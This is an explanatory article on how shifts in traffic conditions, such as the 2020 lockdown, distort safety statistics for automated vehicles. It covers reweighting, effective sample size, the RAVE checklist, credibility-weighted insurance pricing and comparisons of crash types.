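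Discomfort is a distant proxy for crashes, which are much rarer. If the scenes in the second experiment are as long as the cut-in scenes, one day's scenes at 20 mph cover about 6,000 miles. At the rate IIHS found for Waymo, 1.28 police-reported crashes per million miles, a fleet driving that far each day would average one crash about every four months. Outsiders can't repeat the experiments because the logs and the discomfort score are private.

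### A lockdown log of 100,000 scenes

Suppose that, after a lockdown, 1% of the scenes in a log of 100,000 show dense traffic, while the share in ordinary service is 20%. Reweighting gives each dense scene a weight of 0.20/0.01, or 20, and each of the others a weight of 0.80/0.99, or about 0.81.

The log now has the right mix, but 1,000 scenes supply a fifth of the total weight. The usual formula for the effective sample size is

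(w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)² / (w₁² + w₂² + … + wₙ²)

Here the weights add up to 100,000 and their squares to about 464,600, which gives an effective sample size of about 21,500. Reweighting has removed nearly four fifths of the log's precision.

Even an effective sample size of 21,500 can be too optimistic. Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, object that the formula depends only on the weights and not on the quantity being estimated, although the same weights may work well for one quantity and very badly for another. Suppose events occur in 0.5% of quiet scenes and 5% of dense ones. The true rate in ordinary service is then 1.4%, but the rate in the lockdown log is 0.545%. Reweighting brings the expected estimate back to 1.4%, with a 95% interval from about 1.1% to 1.7%. About 7,000 scenes of ordinary driving would give the same precision, a third of the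 number from the formula. If all events happened in dense traffic, the equivalent number would drop to 5,000, the number of ordinary scenes that contain 1,000 dense ones.

Reweighting thus replaces a systematic error (bias) with a larger random one (variance). Lu and colleagues derive the condition under which the exchange pays, assuming that the analyst knows the exact density ratio:

Δ² > (σ²ᵣ − σ²ᵤ) / n

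Here Δ is the bias of the uncorrected rate, σ²ᵣ and σ²ᵤ are the variances per scene with and without reweighting, and n is the number of scenes. In the invented log, Δ is 0.855 percentage points, and reweighting gives a more accurate rate on average if the log has more than about 2,600 scenes. In a smaller log, the uncorrected rate is more accurate on average, because the corrected rate depends heavily on a few dense scenes and varies too much.

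Capping the dense scenes' weight at 10 gives them 11% of the total weight instead of 20%, so the expected estimate is 1.0%, between the uncorrected rate and the true one. The table shows the typical (root-mean-square) error of each method, in percentage points.

| Log | Uncorrected | Weight capped at 10 | Full weight of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 scenes, 1,000 dense | 0.86 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| 2,000 scenes, 20 dense | 0.87 | 0.70 | 1.00 |

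The cap triples the error in the large log but gives the best result of the three in the small one, so the right value of B depends on the size of the log. *Exploring Pareto smoothing in sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) describes a rule by Ionides that sets the cap at the average weight times the square root of the number of observations. The cap would be 316 for the large log and about 45 for the small one, so a weight of 20 would stay unchanged in both, although a lower cap would have helped in the small log.

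The full procedure might correct the log less than this calculation assumes, because the procedure gives a weight of 1 to everything outside the regions it detects. If it detected only the dense region, the dense scenes would have 16.8% of the total weight instead of 20%, and the estimate would be 1.26%.

### Overlap and unchanged risk on emptied streets

The correction depends on two assumptions, and a lockdown could break either. The first is overlap, which fails if the log contains no dense scenes, because pₖ is then zero and the ratio qₖ/pₖ is undefined.

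The classifier's accuracy barely reveals this. The best possible accuracy is 59.5% when 1% of the log's scenes are dense and 60% when none are, both low enough for the procedure to continue to reweighting. In *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates*, D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017) prove that good overlap limits how accurate any classifier can be. Very high accuracy is therefore a sign of poor overlap, but overlap can also be poor when accuracy is modest. The procedure would stop for the first section's invented city, where accuracy would be 72.5%, even though simple reweighting corrects that city's log.

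The local search checks for overlap and rejects a neighbourhood if too few of its scenes come from one of the periods. The analyst can set the minimum as high as 5%. When the search compares equal numbers of scenes from both periods, the dense scenes in the invented log make up only one in 21 of their neighbourhoods, or 4.8%. The strictest setting would therefore reject a typical dense neighbourhood and leave its scenes at a weight of 1. This is a sensible precaution against unreliable weights, but an analyst who looked only at the final rate might think it had been corrected when the most important scenes had received no correction.

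The second assumption, unchanged risk, is that scenes with the same 64 numbers have the same expected event rate in both periods. This can still hold if other drivers speed, because the encoder records their speed and faster scenes can be weighted separately. A change that the encoder does not record is more serious, for example if drivers pay less attention on empty roads but otherwise move as before.

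The few dense scenes left in a lockdown may also be unusual. Suppose most of them are slow queues outside supermarkets, so that events occur in 2% of the dense scenes instead of the usual 5%. If the encoder does not distinguish these queues from ordinary dense traffic, reweighting gives a rate of 0.8 × 0.5% + 0.2 × 2%, or 0.8%, well below the true 1.4%. The weights and the effective sample size would be the same as before, so neither would reveal the error.

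The two assumptions also conflict, because recording more detail makes unchanged risk more plausible but overlap harder to achieve. D'Amour and colleagues explain this for studies that compare treated and untreated groups. An encoder that separated supermarket queues from rush-hour traffic would fix the problem in the example above, but it would also show that the log contained hardly any rush-hour traffic to reweight.

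More driving of the same kind helps little. Another 1,000 lockdown scenes would raise the effective sample size only from 21,500 to about 21,715, whereas 1,000 more dense scenes would raise it to about 37,800. In *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents*, Li, Bi and Ding (2026) turn this idea into a method for choosing extra test drives. They minimise the sum, over all situations, of the squared target share divided by the share in the combined data. For the invented log, this sum is 0.2²/0.01 + 0.8²/0.99, or about 4.65. Dividing the log's 100,000 scenes by it gives the effective sample size of 21,500.

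Li and colleagues tested the method in a driving simulator built on Waymo's public recordings. They used logs of human driving to estimate the average safety penalty of an automated driver that behaved differently. With logs alone, the typical error was 0.040 for 500 recorded drives and 0.038 for 2,000, so four times as much data made almost no difference. With 1,000 recorded drives, adding 50 targeted trials reduced the error from 0.038 to 0.011, while adding 50 ordinary trips by the automated driver reduced it to 0.023. With 500 recorded drives and 100 trials, however, ordinary trips did slightly better than targeted ones.

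Test managers can produce the situations they need more easily in a simulator than on city streets. They can send cars to the busiest roads at the busiest hours, but in April 2020 even those roads were quiet.

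## Proposals for deciding how far past miles count

An analyst who can't collect new miles in the right conditions has to decide how much weight to give the existing ones. Road-safety researchers have written rules for comparing such records fairly, and an actuarial paper also calculates the weight.

### The RAVE checklist and a study of 2020

In January 2024, experts from universities, insurers and ADS companies met in Washington to discuss how to compare the crash records of automated vehicles with those of human drivers. Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues (2025) turned the discussion into 15 recommendations in *RAVE Checklist* (RAVE stands for Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation). The authors include staff of Waymo, Cruise and IIHS. Their first recommendation is that crash and mileage data for automated vehicles and human drivers should use the same definition of a crash and the same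 units, and come from matching conditions, such as place and road type.

To see how much the matching matters, suppose a company drove 5 million driverless miles on city streets between April and December 2020 and had 10 police-reported crashes, or 2.0 per million miles. The table compares that rate with three national benchmarks for human drivers, calculated from Stewart's counts.

| Human benchmark | Rate per million miles | ADS compared with humans |
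|---|---|---|
| Crashes, 2019 | 2.07 | 3% lower |
| Crashed vehicles, 2019 | 3.73 | 46% lower |
| Crashed vehicles, 2020 | 3.26 | 39% lower |

The first comparison mismatches units by comparing crashed vehicles with crashes. According to Scanlon and colleagues, the national rate of crashed vehicles is 1.8 times the rate of crashes, and correcting the mismatch changes the result far more than the choice of year does.

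The benchmark year still matters. The 95% interval for the ADS rate runs from 0.96 to 3.68, which includes the 2020 benchmark but narrowly excludes the 2019 one, so the difference is statistically significant only against 2019. Even the 2020 benchmark doesn't quite match, because it includes January and February, when traffic was still normal.

The national figures also differ in place and road type, because they include freeways and small towns, where the company did not drive. If its cars were in San Francisco, their rate would be 66% below the 2022 human rate of 5.86 on the county's surface streets. Scanlon and colleagues describe three ways to deal with such differences: dropping the human driving that has no counterpart, reweighting the human data, or analysing each kind of road separately. Reweighting by hour would be difficult for 2020, because the city's mileage by hour dates from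 2016 and people's daily routines changed in the lockdown. The checklist's examples of influential factors are region, road type, speed limit, vehicle type, time of day and weather. They do not include traffic density, which changed drastically, so the analyst would have to think of it.

Another difference is that human drivers report fewer than half of their crashes to the police, while ADS companies report even trivial contacts. In Waymo's first 7.14 million driverless miles, about half of the reported crashes changed a vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph. Comparing only crashes in which an airbag deployed would avoid most of this difference in reporting, and would also help if police attended fewer minor crashes in 2020. But a result for one severity may not hold for another. In 2020, for example, the human rate fell for all crashes but rose for fatal ones.

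Where some bias is likely to remain, Scanlon and colleagues recommend testing how far the result depends on the assumptions, or choosing assumptions that make the ADS look worse. The cautious benchmark would be the year with the lower human crash rate, which was 2020 for all crashes and 2019 for fatal crashes.

None of these choices changes the ADS rate of 2.0, which may be low because the streets were empty. A well-matched study could therefore conclude that the automated cars crashed less often than human drivers did in the traffic of April to December 2020. It could not extend that conclusion to an ordinary year, and the checklist rules out conclusions beyond the conditions studied.

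The checklist also recommends giving crashes per mile instead of miles per crash, which helps when conditions vary because rates per mile average correctly. In the first section's invented city, the ADS drives 100,000 miles per contact on quiet streets and 16,667 on busy ones. Averaging these by their ordinary shares of 40% and 60% gives 50,000 miles per contact, twice the true figure of 25,000.

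Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo reported in December 2025 that the checklist had helped prompt work on ISO/NP TS 25536, an international standard for such studies, then at a preliminary stage.

### Which months and versions to include

The same Waymo researchers discuss which period a safety figure should cover. A figure for a single software version describes the product on the road, but many versions never drive enough miles for a reliable rate, and there is no agreed threshold for what counts as a new version. An all-time figure uses every mile, but recent changes affect it less and less. A rolling window is a compromise between the two. Scanlon and colleagues also mention a 2018 proposal to keep every mile but give recent ones more weight.

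Suppose a fleet drives 1, 2, 4 and 8 million miles in four successive years, and the first year falls in a lockdown. The lockdown year makes up 6.7% of the weight in the all-time figure. If each mile's weight halves with every year of age, that share drops to 1.2%, and the effective sample size drops from 15 million miles to about 12.4 million. This modest reduction in sample size is acceptable if the software has improved in the meantime.

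However, a mile's age is a better indication of how much the software has changed than of how much traffic has. An analyst using these weights in 2022 would count a mile from 2020 twice as much as one from 2019, although ordinary traffic in 2022 was more like 2019 traffic. Excluding or reweighting the affected months makes more sense for a temporary disruption. Waymo, for example, excluded its supervised Phoenix miles from 2020.

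Excluding unusual months creates a different risk, because a company could call any month with many crashes unusual. Scanlon and colleagues recommend setting the study period before any analysis. A company could not have known the lockdown dates in advance, but it can commit beforehand to a rule, such as reporting separately any month in which traffic counts fall by more than a fifth. The decision would then depend on traffic and not on how many crashes the cars had.

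### Credibility weighting

Insurers have to put a number on the value of past miles, because they quote a premium before a fleet has driven much in a new city. Their traditional method, credibility weighting, blends a fleet's or city's own record with a wider average:

estimate = Z × own rate + (1 − Z) × average rate

The weight Z depends on the miles driven, w:

Z = w / (w + K)

K is the typical variance of the rate within a city divided by the variance between cities. If each city's rate is stable but the cities differ a lot, K is small, and a city's own record soon outweighs the average. K is large when rates vary widely within each city, and the average then gets most of the weight.

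*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* applies this formula to 648 Waymo crashes from June 2025 to April 2026. The paper estimates the mileage, about 116 million miles in total, from Waymo's published milestones. Rates are per million miles.

| City | Million miles | Own rate | Weight Z | Blended rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 46.6 | 2.90 | 0.46 | 4.37 |
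| San Francisco | 36.4 | 6.98 | 0.39 | 6.14 |
| Los Angeles | 25.7 | 7.23 | 0.32 | 6.11 |
| Austin | 7.3 | 10.15 | 0.12 | 6.12 |

These weights imply a K of about 56 million miles, so a city would need that much driving before its own record received half the weight. This is surprisingly high, because if crash counts within a city varied only by chance, the standard estimate of K would be under 1 million miles, and even Austin's weight would be about 0.9.

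Most of the variation the paper measures between software versions and quarters within each city may not be real. About 99% of the crashes involve one version, and the paper's fuller model estimates that this version crashes about 14 times as often as the next. Waymo does not publish mileage by version. If the analysis assigned too many miles to rarely used versions, their crash rates would look far too low, and K would be too high.

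The basic formula counts all miles equally, whatever the conditions. Suppose a fleet's 20 million miles all come from a lockdown that halved its crash rate, and its ordinary rate equals the average. With a K of 56 million, Z is 0.26, and the estimate is 13% too low. The blend reduces the error only because it gives little weight to any small record. With a K of 1 million, the estimate would be 48% too low.

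For cities where the fleet has never driven, the paper adds a measure of how alike two cities are. A neural network turns data on roads, population, land use and past human crashes into 32 numbers for each small map cell, and averaging the cells gives a position φ for each city. The similarity of cities a and b is

S = exp(−‖φ(a) − φ(b)‖² / 2ℓ²)

where ℓ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. Identical cities have a similarity of 1, and very different ones have a similarity near 0.

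With a single reference city, the model moves the new city's estimate away from the average by a fraction S of the reference city's departure (on a logarithmic scale), where S is the similarity between the two cities. The uncertainty about the new city's departure, measured as a variance, falls by a fraction S². Boston's similarity to San Francisco is 0.87, so San Francisco's record would remove about 76% of that variance. At a similarity of 0.5, it would remove only 25%. Past miles therefore count for less in the model when the ODD changes. Their age has no effect, although the model includes a separate term for each software version.

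The approach would fail for a lockdown. San Francisco had the same streets, buildings and resident population figures in April 2020 as a year earlier, so the two periods would have a similarity of almost 1 and the lockdown miles would count in full. The model also adjusts for rain, fog and night driving, but not for traffic density. An insurer could add traffic counts and speeds to the city data, but the model would need data from several levels of traffic to estimate their effect.

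In its demonstration for new cities, the paper predicts 0.68 crashes per million miles in Miami, 0.98 in Denver and 1.18 in Boston, far below the 2.90 to 10.15 that Waymo had in its existing cities. The gap is probably there because the printed formula for a new city leaves out the software-version term, which multiplies the rate by about 6 for the dominant version. Including it would raise the predictions to roughly 4.2, 6.0 and 7.2, in line with the other cities. The predictions should not be used as printed to set a price.

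They also count every reported crash regardless of fault. An insurer would have to use liability claims instead, and those against Waymo are much rarer, at about 0.43 per million miles.

There is also no evidence yet that the similarity measure improves predictions. The paper predicted each of the four cities' crashes from the other three. Allowing crash rates to differ between cities worked far better than using one rate for all, but the learned similarity did slightly worse than treating every city as equally related. Four cities are too few to determine whether the measure helps. In simulations where the learned similarity was correct by design, about 12 cities were needed for an 80% chance of showing that it beat a simpler distance measure.

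### Crash types without mileage

Credibility weights require mileage, which few ADS companies publish. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* avoids the problem by comparing the kinds of crashes that automated and human-driven vehicles have, given that a crash occurred. It uses 2,450 crashes reported to NHTSA between 2021 and 2026 and compares the 828 from 2021 to 2024 with a national sample of police-reported crashes of human-driven vehicles from the same years.

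Single-vehicle crashes and crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path both make up a smaller share of driverless cars' crashes, as the benchmark section described. Both findings held under five definitions of a reportable crash and two of driverless operation. The definitions matter because companies fill in the forms differently. Waymo enters no operator for a driverless car, but Cruise entered a remote operator. An analyst who selected only reports with no operator would get 456 crashes, all but one of them Waymo's.

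Tows are also an unreliable sign of severity. The automated vehicle alone was towed in 791 crashes and the other vehicle in 159, even though the automated vehicle is usually the one hit. Operators collect a car that can't resume driving itself, however light the damage. If any tow counts as a sign of severity, reversing crashes appear to have 10 times their usual share among automated vehicles, but none remain if only tows of the other vehicle count.

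A language model assigned the crash types from the operators' descriptions, and it agreed with NHTSA's coded data in 74% of the cases that could be checked. Its errors do not weaken the single-vehicle finding. The model found all 59 single-vehicle crashes in the coded data but mislabeled some other crashes as single-vehicle, so correcting its errors makes the difference from human drivers larger. The turning result is less certain, because the coded data do not record which way the vehicles were heading. When the paper counted every left turn and U-turn involving another vehicle as a crash of this type, the ADS share stayed below the human share in the unweighted comparisons, but not after reweighting the human crashes to ADS conditions.

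Neither result gives the risk per mile, because a share can fall while the rate rises:

ratio of rates for one type = ratio of shares × ratio of overall crash rates

The same mix of crash types can occur at very different crash rates. Suppose turning crashes make up 0.4 times as large a share of ADS crashes as of human drivers' crashes. If the overall ADS crash rate were 68% below the human rate, as IIHS found for Waymo, the ADS rate of turning crashes would be 0.4 × 0.32, or about 0.13, times the human rate. If the overall ADS rate were three times the human rate, the ADS rate of turning crashes would be 1.2 times the human rate.

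The share of each crash type also depends on traffic. The rear-end share rose among the collisions Tan studied in California after March 2020 and fell among crashes in Detroit. Comparing crash types therefore doesn't require mileage, but it does require similar conditions on both sides. The human data include 2021, when many people were still driving unusually fast, which may have raised the human share of single-vehicle crashes.

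Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo doubt that crashes can be used in place of mileage at all. They consider induced exposure, the basis of the striking-to-struck ratio in the first section, "likely ill-suited" to an ADS because a system that does all the driving may change how often any type of crash happens. Even automatic emergency braking, a much smaller change to the car, may slightly reduce how often a car is rear-ended. The comparison of crash types does not use induced exposure.

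### Compliance reports as evidence

Lin and colleagues argue that much of the difficulty comes from using data for a purpose they were not collected for. Regulators require disengagement and crash reports to monitor companies. Even complete and accurate reports may not support a claim that one system is safer than another, or that a system has become safer.

They describe several gaps between such records and claims about safety. Most of these gaps affect the claim that Waymo's software became more than twice as safe in 2020, which is based on a 56% fall in its disengagement rate. A disengagement is not a crash, traffic was thinner that year, and only the company held the detailed logs needed to check whether its operators had changed their habits.

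To prevent such leaps, Lin and colleagues propose an "evaluation contract", a written statement that starts with the claim and then specifies the evidence it needs. It would state the capability, the event that measures it, the exposure, the conditions to which the claim applies, how the data were recorded and who can inspect them. A contract for the 2020 claim would have to name ordinary traffic as the target, which would immediately show that the data came from different conditions. But the proposal is conceptual and sets no thresholds, so a company would have to disclose a 30% fall in traffic, but a regulator would have no standard for judging whether that was too much.

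Researchers can fill some of these gaps. Lin and colleagues, discussing the 7.14-million-mile study by Kusano and colleagues, accept that a study that adds mileage and a matched human benchmark supports a much stronger claim than raw reports do. Scanlon and colleagues had already called on ADS companies to release their mileage and say where and when the cars drove, whether or not the law requires it. The two groups therefore disagree little, since both think that reports to regulators are insufficient alone and that adding mileage helps only if the conditions also match.

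The operators' interest in the result is harder to deal with. American carmakers with nearly 70% of the market have found one way to handle this for driver-assistance systems. They share data through the non-profit MITRE, under rules that protect commercial secrets and hide which company is which, and their partnership has published reports on how effective these systems are across the whole fleet. A similar arrangement for robotaxis could allow outsiders to reweight a record by hour and traffic density without operators having to publish individual trips.

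This arrangement can only use data the companies have kept. Lin and colleagues recommend deciding before deployment what data later evaluations will need, because missing information on exposure may be impossible to recover. For sudden changes in traffic, the most useful addition to the records would be a summary of how many vehicles surrounded the car on each trip and how fast they were going, which the cars' sensors already measure.
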